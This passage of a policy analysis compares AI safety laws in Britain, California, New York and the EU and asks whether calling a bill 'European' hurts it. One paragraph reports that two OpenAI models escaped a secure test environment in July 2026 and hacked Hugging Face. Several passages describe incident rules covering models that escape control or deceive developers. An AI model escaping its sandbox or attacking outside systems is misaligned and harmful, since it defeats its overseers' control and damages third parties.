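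But Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so companies would give up less by leaving it. A short delay could also matter a lot if defenders needed a new model to find security flaws before attackers did. Reynolds's argument is strongest on the risk that a company that resented a British law could stop sharing unreleased models with the institute while still selling finished ones to British customers.

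The growth agenda explains why other bills came first. Starmer made growth his central aim and expected AI to provide some of it. The Regulating for Growth Bill relaxes rules rather than adding them. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package to help British AI companies expand and to spread the benefits to "every postcode". None of this required ministers to abandon a law for the largest developers, few of which are British. But they seem to have worried that any AI law would make Britain look less welcoming to investors.

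Copyright caused much of the delay in 2025. Musicians, writers and film-makers were furious at the government's preferred plan, which would have let developers train on published work unless its owner objected. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer and former film director, led a campaign in the Lords to make developers disclose which works they had used. The two houses sent a data bill back and forth for weeks over her amendment before the bill became law without it in June 2025. Ministers could expect the same fight over any AI bill. They decided to deal with safety and copyright in a single bill, so the safety rules had to wait for a copyright settlement that neither side was close to accepting.

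Copyright and growth therefore explain the first postponements fairly well, though Washington was already a factor. They do not explain why Reynolds opposed a testing law in principle in December 2026. The best explanation for his opposition is the one he gave, which was the fear of losing American models.

### The case for a British law

The Ada Lovelace Institute described the Conservative approach as "all eyes, no hands", the line critics quoted most. Kidron and Twycross both used it against the government in the Lords. The institute complained that Britain had become good at watching for risks without acquiring "powers and resources to prevent those risks". For example, the AI Security Institute cannot order a developer to delay a release, even if it finds a dangerous capability.

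The institute had also found gaps between existing regulators. Holmes gave the example of a job applicant who has no obvious regulator to complain to if an AI system unfairly rejects them. Once they take effect, the AI Act's high-risk rules will cover such cases.

Fairfax was more concerned about catastrophe. In the Lords, he read out part of a statement by Western and Chinese scientists, who wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds. He also thought it strange that Sunak could talk about a threat to human survival and then decline to regulate it. In December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians supported a campaign by ControlAI, a British safety group, for binding rules on the most powerful systems. A year later Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, said that testing before release should become the norm, though this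 need not mean a legal duty.

Reynolds had said that making rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, even if other countries built it. The EU reaches American developers this way, and Britain already does the same with imported cars and medicines. Byrne's argument weakens Reynolds's complaint, and so does the fact that Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, has its headquarters in London, although its owner is American.

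Some critics used the Brussels effect as an argument for a British law. The Commons science and technology committee warned in August 2023 that if Britain waited too long, the AI Act could become the standard everyone followed and be hard to displace. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, told the Lords that companies needed common international standards for testing and audit so they could sell the same product under different countries' laws.

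British companies that sell AI systems in the EU must deal with the AI Act whatever Parliament does. A company in Leeds that sells CV-sorting software to French employers will have to meet the high-risk rules when they begin, and appoint a representative inside the EU. The Act can also apply to a system that runs in Britain if customers use its results in the EU. The freedom that Donelan described therefore most benefits companies that don't sell to the EU. For companies that do, a British law similar to the Act would add little work, but a very different one would require a second set of paperwork.

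The best argument against copying the Act is that Britain would have no vote on later changes to it. If Britain had adopted the high-risk rules with their original dates, the EU's late postponement would have forced Britain to rush through a matching delay or enforce them before the EU did. A law limited to the most capable models would avoid most of this problem, since the EU left its duties for those models unchanged.

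### A milder warning than America's

British ministers seldom attack the AI Act the way American politicians do. No one in the Lords debate said anything like Michael Kratsios's remark that such rules were "an absolute disaster", and the minister opposing Holmes's bill spoke of learning from the EU. Britain's long membership of the EU may be part of the reason. Kirkhope had helped make European law and many of his listeners had spent years debating it, so they had less need to rely on a caricature of it.

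Opponents of a bill usually made the comparison with Europe in Washington and Sacramento, but in the Lords the bill's own supporters made it at least as often, to show that they had found something simpler. Britain's withdrawal from the EU made this easy, since nobody could plausibly accuse Holmes of taking instructions from Brussels.

British speakers did not often treat AI safety as a European idea either. A Conservative prime minister had hosted the first safety summit and founded the institute that tests AI models, so it was hard for his party to call such tests foreign. Stowell could warn against following the Europeans and ask for safety tests in the same speech.

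Smith's article came closer to the American style. It appeared in the online magazine UnHerd with a caption saying Britain was "following in the EU's regulatory footsteps". But Smith herself accepted that the risks of AI were real and that government had a role in reducing them. She objected that Parliament would probably have only one day to examine the new powers, and that Britain depended on American and Chinese models.

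## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: European rules as a point in favour

While Britain kept postponing its bill, two American states passed laws on the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the new law took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Both laws overlap heavily with the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI made the best-known appeal to that overlap, as it wanted California to accept the European code in place of the state's own rules.

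### What the laws require

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, what safeguards they apply, how they protect unreleased models from theft and how they use outside evaluators. Each developer chooses its own standards but must then follow them. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of risks from models it uses internally.

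A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects safety staff who report dangers.

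The final RAISE Act repeats much of this word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. Large developers must fund a new state office to administer the law, and they must file a statement identifying the company and its main owners before operating a frontier model in New York. Senator Ted Cruz's "DMV" jibe about SB 1047 fits RAISE a little better than it fit SB 1047, although New York registers companies rather than models and doesn't have to approve the filing.

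### How each law shrank

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the cuts to the California bill. Late amendments removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covered.

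Another amendment made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Because SB 53 makes loss of control reportable only if it kills or injures someone, OpenAI probably had no duty to tell California about the incident unless the models had also deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

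New York's legislature had passed a much stronger bill in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to the conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

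The amended RAISE Act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that it closely follows SB 53. New York dropped a ban on releasing high-risk models, the provision that most resembled SB 1047. The final law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

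### The overlap with the EU Code of Practice

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta, compares nine sets of rules for frontier models, including both state laws and the Code's chapter on safety and security. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, disclose it in some form, and assess and reduce risks, though the details differ.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final text | EU Code, safety and security |
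| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can designate others |
| Revenue test for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | Required, with exceptions |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
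| Whistleblowers | Protected | No provision | Protected by a separate EU directive |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The Code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators. The Code also covers more kinds of harm, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

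Any model above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is also above the EU's threshold of 10^25. In May 2026, CSIS counted three models above California's threshold and about fifteen between the two, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Developers seldom publish how much compute they use in training, so the real numbers were probably higher.

The European rules are a point in favour of the state laws because a developer that sells a frontier model in Europe must already assess its dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It can reuse most of that work to comply with the California and New York laws. The remaining cost is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. It is mainly extra paperwork, such as the internal-use summaries, New York's filing and fee, and checking each incident against three definitions.

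The state laws matter even if companies already do the required work under European rules, because the EU could weaken those rules and American whistleblowers can't rely on a European directive. The state laws also make more information public, since the EU's Code of Practice often lets developers give their full framework only to the European Commission.

Supporters in California tended to make much the same argument about cost, but they pointed to what companies already did voluntarily rather than to EU rules. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support, which the committee quoted, that SB 53 "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The letter named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar policies.

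### Who signed the Code

The Commission published the Code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By early August, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had signed, though Google warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show that it does so in some other way. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's initial list of signatories.

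Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security. It said that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. So a company with strong objections to European regulation accepted the part that most resembles SB 53.

### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane, wrote to Newsom that the EU Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California" (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He asked the state to consider developers compliant with California's requirements when they "sign onto a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP" (the Code) or make a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

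The letter therefore asked California to accept the European code, but only as one of two options. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code and had agreed to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models for national security risks.

The second option would have weakened SB 53 considerably, because a voluntary testing agreement need not require a company to publish a safety framework or protect whistleblowers. Even for the first option, Lehane mentioned only signing the Code, not following it. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critic writing as nomadsvagabonds called the proposal "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning that OpenAI was shopping for the easiest rules.

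Lehane's best argument was that sophisticated testing requires expertise and access to secret information that national agencies have and a state lacks. But SB 53 doesn't ask California to test any models. He also warned against an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a state law that critics blame for slowing construction. His example of harmful regulation was Californian, and he described the EU as one of the "leading democracies" whose standards the state should match.

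Three months earlier, Sam Altman had told Cruz that an EU-style requirement for prior approval would be "disastrous". The Code requires no such approval, so OpenAI could hold both positions. OpenAI played down the European connection in public. When it introduced the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of a patchwork of state rules and called for alignment with national standards and, "by virtue of US leadership", emerging global ones.

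California did not accept the proposal. The final SB 53 lets the state recognise only federal rules as a substitute, and only for incident reporting. RAISE has nearly the same clause. But both laws require developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate international standards, so a company can still point to its work under the Code. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI has written a governance framework that addresses risks as California's law defines them.

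A year after the letter and a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but might also be necessary.

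### What opponents of SB 53 said

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, CCIA and TechNet, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed a long excerpt from their letter, in which they complained that a paperwork error could cost $1 million, that companies had no period to correct mistakes, and that reports to the state might expose trade secrets to hackers. They don't mention Europe in the excerpt.

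The trade groups also objected that the revenue test exempted small developers of dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They wanted "a risk-based framework for all frontier models". Europe already has something like this, because the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its size or its developer's revenue. On this point, the groups were asking California to move closer to the AI Act.

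Opponents could have found better evidence of European influence on SB 53 than on SB 1047. The committee wrote that the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". That report, written by experts Newsom had appointed, also cited the AI Act as an example of flexible criteria for deciding which models to cover.

CSIS nonetheless doubts that SB 53 and RAISE are products of the Brussels effect. It traces much of the common ground to President Biden's 2023 executive order and to people who worked on several of the texts. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the Code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped lead another working group and co-wrote the California report. The European law may still have inspired particular features of the state laws, but ideas clearly moved in both directions.

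In the month that Newsom signed SB 53, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute repeated the warning about Europe to Congress. But he was arguing for federal preemption in general, and two other supporters of preemption at the same hearing had some praise for SB 53.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored RAISE, ran for Congress in 2026 in a heavily Democratic Manhattan district. Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen, spent $7.6 million against him through a subsidiary. Groups partly funded by Anthropic spent over $10 million on his side, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

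Leading the Future said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead. It called Bores's views extreme and accused him of being bought by Anthropic. His rivals repeated that accusation, and one of them, Jack Schlossberg, told him he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

Brown and colleagues do not mention Europe in their account of the campaign, and neither does Bores when he describes his opponents to Gioino (2026) in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*. Someone may have made the comparison with European law in an advertisement or a mailing. But voters in such a liberal district were unlikely to mind the resemblance, and a story about corporate money was much more useful.

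Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. The result is weak evidence of how popular RAISE is, because Lasher had supported it too. Brad Carson, who ran one of the groups backing Bores, said before the vote that "we win either way".

Bores later told Gioino that the opposition to RAISE had come from a small part of Silicon Valley that wanted no AI regulation. That is too simple, since Leading the Future accepted the amended law. But the group then spent millions against the law's sponsor, which could easily discourage other legislators from proposing anything stronger.

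### Wiener's case for a national standard

Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, argued in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that he described it as promoting transparency without impeding innovation. He called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do the same. He admitted it was too early to judge the law, which had been in force for about a month. He also said third-party audits might return under California's next governor.

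Events have supported part of his case. The federal draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 has the same core requirements for frontier models as the state laws, according to CSIS. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill that year, which adds a requirement for outside audits. If Congress adopts the Californian approach, American and European duties for the largest developers will be closer still, without Congress having to borrow directly from EU law.

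### Why the European label stuck less

SB 53 gave opponents much less to attack than SB 1047 had. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its ban on releasing dangerous models and its rules for operators of computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even Europeans who strongly supported AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome. SB 53 mostly requires large companies to publish and follow their own plans, so it is hard to portray as heavy-handed, whether or not it resembles a European law.

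Yet the narrower scope made little difference to the legislature. SB 53 passed its final Senate vote by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and SB 1047 had passed by 30 to 9. The important change was that Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047. He said he objected to SB 1047 because it selected models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. SB 53 hardly meets that objection, since it still selects models by computing power and adds a test of the developer's revenue.

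The expert report probably helped to change Newsom's mind. After the veto, he had asked for a policy based on evidence, and the group he appointed included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener could then present his bill as the governor's own policy. Even the trade groups quoted the report in their letter, arguing that the bill departed from it. Their argument had some basis, because the report had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size.

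Company support also mattered. Anthropic had said in 2024 that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and in 2025 it endorsed SB 53 outright. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but by then it was citing the EU Code as a good substitute for state rules, so it could hardly attack SB 53 for resembling that code.

A shift in public opinion is the weakest explanation for why the laws passed. In a survey from February and March 2026 that Gioino cites, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But Newsom had signed SB 53 months earlier, before the most alarming incidents of 2026. In New York, Hochul signed the weaker version of RAISE in late March, when most of the public already wanted more regulation.

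## Has the association with Europe harmed safety proposals?

On the evidence so far, the association with Europe has probably had a small effect on safety proposals, though some kinds of harm would be very hard to detect. Some opponents called SB 1047 European, and Governor Newsom vetoed it, but the bill also had Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi against it. The veto doesn't show that the comparison hurt the bill unless there is some reason to think the bill would have done better without it.

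### What would count as harm

The most obvious harm would be lost votes. Good evidence would be a legislator or governor who was open to a bill, heard it compared to European regulation and then turned against it, preferably citing Europe as a reason. A no vote from someone who opposes all AI regulation isn't evidence of this harm. There is no clear example of such a switch on any of the bills. SB 1047 and SB 53 both passed the California legislature easily, and Newsom, Polis and Youngkin all left Europe out of their published objections to the bills sent to them. Governors don't publish every reason they have, but Youngkin, a Republican rejecting a bill that did borrow from the AI Act, had little to lose by citing Europe.

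Sponsors might also weaken a bill in advance so that nobody can call it European. Early drafts and emails could show this directly. If it happened, the dropped provisions would probably be the most European ones, but in the safety bills they mostly weren't. The later bills dropped SB 1047's shutdown duty and its ban on releasing dangerous models, neither of which resembled the Act's rules for such models. They kept safety frameworks and incident reports, which are also in the Code of Practice. Outside audits are a partial exception, because the later bills dropped them and the Code has a similar provision. The rewritten Texas bill is the best candidate for this kind of harm, but it dealt with discrimination rather than safety.

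Officials who avoid the subject leave the least evidence. It would take interviews or internal papers to show that they wanted a safety law but gave up on it because it would look European. Britain is the most likely place to find such papers, since Labour promised binding rules and never introduced them. The reasons ministers and their sources have given so far concern Washington, copyright and access to American models.

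Finally, the public might turn against safety rules. A poll that repeats the same question over several years could show a fall in support, but not what caused it. An experiment is better for finding the cause, because researchers can tell one randomly chosen group that a policy is foreign, tell another group nothing about its origin, and compare the answers.

### Do foreign examples put Americans off?

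American politicians often behave as if associating a proposal with another country harms it. In a 2015 Democratic primary debate, Hillary Clinton rejected Denmark as a model, saying "We are not Denmark. I love Denmark." Government Executive (2015) reported that commentators thought she had got the better of Bernie Sanders, and described a deeply ingrained American resistance to copying other countries.

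Experiments on voters mostly suggest that foreign associations do not harm a proposal. Katerina Linos asked a representative sample of Americans whether they supported universal health care in one experiment and paid maternity leave in another. According to Opinio Juris, some people first learned that Canada had adopted the policy, others that most Western countries had, that the UN recommended it, or that American experts did. A baseline group learned none of this. In her article on family policy, *Diffusion through Democracy* (Linos, 2011), she reported that American voters shifted their positions "substantially" when they heard about foreign choices or UN recommendations. She argues that foreign examples help voters judge their own politicians' proposals.

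She also found that voters hear mostly about large and nearby countries. The details of the AI Act are unlikely to reach many Americans through the news, so their first impression of it may well come from someone arguing about an American bill.

Hearing that a foreign policy worked affects whether people support a similar one at home. *Learning about successfully implemented sustainability policies abroad*, by Mackin, Spelman and Waytz, reports four experiments with 2,524 Americans in total. Some participants were told about policies, such as wind power, that had succeeded elsewhere. Their support for similar American policies rose, whether the example came from France or Colombia. The warning about the AI Act describes a failure, so these results don't show that the warning is harmless. They do suggest that a policy's foreign origin is not enough to make Americans reject it.

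Legislators may react differently from voters. In an experiment reported in *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, Butler, Volden and colleagues (2015) told local officials across the United States how other communities had intervened in zoning or home foreclosures, then asked whether they wanted to learn more. Conservatives were less interested than liberals. But when the description said that the policy had succeeded, or that Republicans had tried it, conservatives were as interested as liberals who had read a description that said neither. About two-thirds of these conservatives wanted to know more.

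American conservatives hear that the AI Act failed and that Brussels officials wrote it. Associating a safety proposal with Europe is therefore likely to hurt it most among conservative legislators, many of whom would vote against a new regulation anyway.

Two experiments are more relevant to the arguments about AI. In *Can IOs influence attitudes about regulating "Big Tech"?*, Chapman and Li (2023) showed Americans a news story that called for tighter rules on technology companies and quoted either a UN official, a London-based privacy group or the US Federal Trade Commission. On average, the source made no significant difference. But the international sources raised support among people who favoured international cooperation, while the American agency was more effective among those who didn't. About 850 of the 1,200 respondents agreed that large technology companies needed stricter regulation,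 which left limited room for any message to raise support.

The other experiment tested a complaint much like the one that Europe is imposing its rules on America. In 2012 the EU was trying to charge foreign airlines for their carbon emissions on flights to and from Europe. Bernauer, Gampfer and Kachi (2014), in *European unilateralism and involuntary burden-sharing in global climate politics*, told some Americans that the rule would raise ticket prices and others that it infringed American sovereignty. Hearing that the price increase would be large cut support for the rule by 15 percentage points, and willingness to act in support of it by 22. Two of the three messages about sovereignty had no significant effect. The third, much more explicit, lowered support and increased the wish to retaliate, by 6 to 14 points depending on the question. About three-quarters of the American sample were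 Democrats, so a more typical group might have cared more about sovereignty. The experiment measured opinions of the EU's own rule, and people may object less to an American law that resembles a European one.

Cost seems to have mattered more than foreignness there, and competition may matter too. *International Economic Relations and American Support for Antitrust Policy* reports a survey experiment on antitrust law in which Americans were especially concerned about putting domestic companies at a disadvantage to foreign ones. If the same is true of AI, "Europe fell behind" should persuade more people than "this idea is European", and a warning about China might persuade even more.

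Republican voters may support a policy even if Europe tried it first. *Carbon Copy* (Ingles, Sun and Tingley, 2024) asked about 1,500 Americans whether their country should adopt a carbon charge on imports, as the EU had done the year before. About 63% were in favour, including 51% of Republicans.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have tested whether labelling an AI rule as European changes support for it, though such an experiment would be fairly easy to run.

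Everyone would read the same short description of a bill that would require companies training the largest AI models to publish a safety plan, test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and report serious incidents. One group would read nothing else. A second would also read that the bill resembles rules already in force in the EU. A third would instead read that opponents expect it to drive AI companies away, and a fourth would read both statements.

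Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the label alone. Comparing the last two would show whether mentioning Europe adds anything to an objection that opponents would have raised anyway. The second question is the harder one in all the real cases. If about 60% of people supported the plain version, researchers would need roughly 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop.

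The test is worth repeating with a bill on hiring software, since the label may hurt a bill more if it covers ordinary businesses. Researchers should also try it on legislators and their staff, perhaps by asking whether they want to read more about the bill, as Butler and Volden's team did. Far fewer legislators than voters would take part, so that version could detect only large effects.

### What the polls say

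Polls show broad support for regulating AI in both countries, though the questions are often vague. In an American survey from early 2026, for example, most people, including most Republicans, said the government had done too little.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of seven countries in December 2025. They asked, "Generally speaking, to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" Agreement was strongest in Britain, the United States and China. Across all seven countries, left-right ideology had no significant effect on the answers.

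Respondents could agree with that question without giving anything up, so the second part of the survey is more useful. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies took charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Britain, Germany and the United States had the strongest preferences for safety. British and American respondents both preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies. The British also favoured international rules, while Americans had no clear preference.

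Lundgren and Tallberg concluded from a survey that the EU's approach comes closest to what people want and that the American approach is the furthest from it, even among Americans. But the proposals in the survey were not labelled as European, and they concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war rather than the testing of frontier models. A respondent could choose rules like Europe's and still dislike a bill after a politician called it European.

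The polls on SB 1047 show how much a bill's description can matter. The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that 65% of Californians supported the bill, according to *California's AI Act Vetoed*. More than 80% agreed that developers of advanced AI should have to build in safety measures. Opponents published their own poll, which the blog Astral Codex Ten criticised as very biased, parodying its question as one about a horrible bill that would devastate innovation by creating a giant bureaucracy.

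Supporters and opponents then agreed on a fair wording, and a poll using it found that Californians supported the bill by 62% to 25%. Astral Codex Ten's account of the campaign relied on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, so opponents might describe the dispute differently. Still, 62% is close to the AI Policy Institute's figure, and the blog reported strong support among Republicans and technology workers as well as Democrats.

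### Why a popular bill can still fail

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 anyway, and probably lost little political support by doing so. Few people choose a governor for his views on testing AI models, but the companies and investors who opposed the bill cared a great deal and had ways to reach him. Astral Codex Ten suspected, without direct evidence, that Newsom was returning a favour to Ron Conway, an investor who gave $200,000 to the 2021 campaign against recalling Newsom and apparently lobbied against SB 1047.

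*California's AI Act Vetoed* notes that Newsom signed 19 other AI bills that year. If he feared looking like a European regulator, that fear did not stop him from signing those bills.

People with political influence may also want something different from the general public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs were less inclined than others to prioritize safety over innovation, though they were more supportive of government authority. Most legislators and lobbyists belong to this group. The comparison with Europe could therefore harm safety proposals without affecting opinion polls, if it persuaded a few dozen legislators or one governor. However, the dislike of foreign rules that Jeff Le found in both parties is a general attitude, which may not change any votes.

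The European label may matter more in Washington than it did in Sacramento. Londono (2026) noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the new Congress has an appetite for AI rules but that any bill must survive a presidential veto. Trump's officials have attacked the AI Act by name, which Newsom never did. A federal safety bill that looked European would give those officials an easy reason to advise a veto, although they could find others.

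### Likeness, labelling and outcomes

The table below compares eight proposals. The entries in the second and third columns are rough judgements.

| Proposal | Likeness to EU rules | Comparison with Europe | Other main arguments or obstacles | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California (safety) | Partial | Occasional, mostly from think tanks and trade groups | Companies leaving, open models, immature science | Passed, then vetoed |
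| SB 24-205, Colorado (discrimination) | Strong | Prominent, mostly after it passed | Cost, complexity, patchwork | Signed, delayed, then replaced |
| HB 2094, Virginia (discrimination) | Strong | Prominent among critics, absent from the veto statement | Burden on small firms, existing law | Passed, then vetoed |
| HB 1709, Texas (discrimination and banned uses) | Strongest | Prominent among critics | Burden on business | Sponsor replaced it with a lighter bill, which became law |
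| Holmes's bill, Britain (general) | Weak | Frequent, often from supporters | Too early, burden on firms, no government support | Passed the Lords, then lapsed |
| Labour's promised bill, Britain (safety) | Partial, from what Labour said | Occasional | Washington, copyright, growth | Never introduced |
| SB 53, California (safety) | Substantial, especially with the Code | Rare | Fines, paperwork, trade secrets | Signed |
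| RAISE Act, New York (safety) | Substantial, especially with the Code | Little sign of it | Broad duties, patchwork | Signed after heavy cuts |

Safety proposals that more closely resembled European rules did not fail more often. The two with the most overlap became law, while SB 1047, which included several duties that European rules don't impose, did not. The three bills closest to the Act's high-risk rules all failed or were replaced by lighter measures, but they would also have imposed duties on many ordinary businesses, which is enough to explain most of the opposition.

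Comparison with Europe fits the outcomes better. Of the six American bills, four were noticeably compared with Europe. Governors vetoed two of those, and lighter laws replaced the other two. The two bills that mostly escaped the comparison are law. If the comparisons were unrelated to the outcomes, a split this neat would happen by chance only one time in fifteen.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Anyone rating these bills already knows how they ended, and so may remember more talk of Europe around the failures. Colorado's law counts as a failure only because of what happened two years after it passed, and most of the comparisons with Europe came after the governor had signed it. The more demanding bills also attracted more criticism of every kind, so they would tend to be both labelled European and vetoed even if the label had no influence on the veto.

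California's two AI safety bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, make the best comparison because they had the same sponsor and went to the same governor a year apart. The Assembly's analysis named the AI Act as an inspiration for SB 53, yet opponents emphasized Europe less than they had with SB 1047, and Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing the earlier bill. But SB 53's lighter duties and the report by his own experts can explain why he signed it, even if the weaker association with Europe made no difference.

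It is also unclear whether the comparison with Europe helped the people who used it. Supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws relied on it more openly than opponents of SB 1047 had, but Republicans still split over the moratorium.

### Should advocates cite Europe?

Many supporters of AI rules distance their proposals from the EU. Anthropic presented SB 53 as putting into law what American companies already did, and Lord Holmes's allies promised something much simpler than the AI Act. This gives opponents less to quote. When Scott Wiener mentioned European help with SB 1047's definition of AI, a16z soon used the remark against him.

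Butler and colleagues' findings also support this approach, at least with conservatives. If Republican officials pay most attention to what other Republicans have tried, a sponsor like Jay Obernolte will do more for a safety bill than praise from the European Commission. Advocates lose little by leaving Europe out, since they can trace most of their proposals to American sources.

The argument for citing Europe is that opponents will call almost any rule European anyway. The R Street Institute did so with SB 1047, and Senator Ted Cruz came close with voluntary standards. If the label is unavoidable, an advocate who never mentions Europe gives up a useful precedent, since the largest developers already work under the AI Act and still sell their models in Europe. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Gross that American companies say they already do much of what the Act requires,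 including testing and reporting. He expected the EU's greatest influence to come from bringing experts together on an approach that was half industry and half government. The Code of Practice roughly fits that description, and OpenAI itself presented it to Newsom as a substitute for state rules.

The precedent is still weak. The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026, so Europe can show that companies can comply on paper, but it has little evidence that the rules prevent disasters.

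After SB 1047 was vetoed, a related disagreement began over how broad the next bill should be. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether people worried about catastrophe should back one large AI bill together with unions, actors and campaigners against misinformation. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Ball warned that the safety movement could become "just another generic left-wing cause". He suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as transparency and whistleblower protection, both of which SB 53 later included. The blog's author was more tempted by an alliance, partly because socialist magazines had covered SB 1047 more fairly than he expected.

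A large bill of that kind would overlap much more with the AI Act, so the charge of copying Europe would be more accurate. It would also give thousands of ordinary companies a reason to oppose rules on frontier models that would otherwise not affect them. That seems a better reason to keep safety bills narrow than fear of being accused of copying Europe.

Whether supporters of a narrow bill should mention Europe probably depends on the listener. If a legislator asks what compliance will cost, supporters should say that the biggest developers already do similar work for the EU. If a conservative asks whose idea it was, they can truthfully cite Biden's executive order and the companies' own promises, though the promises will be better received.
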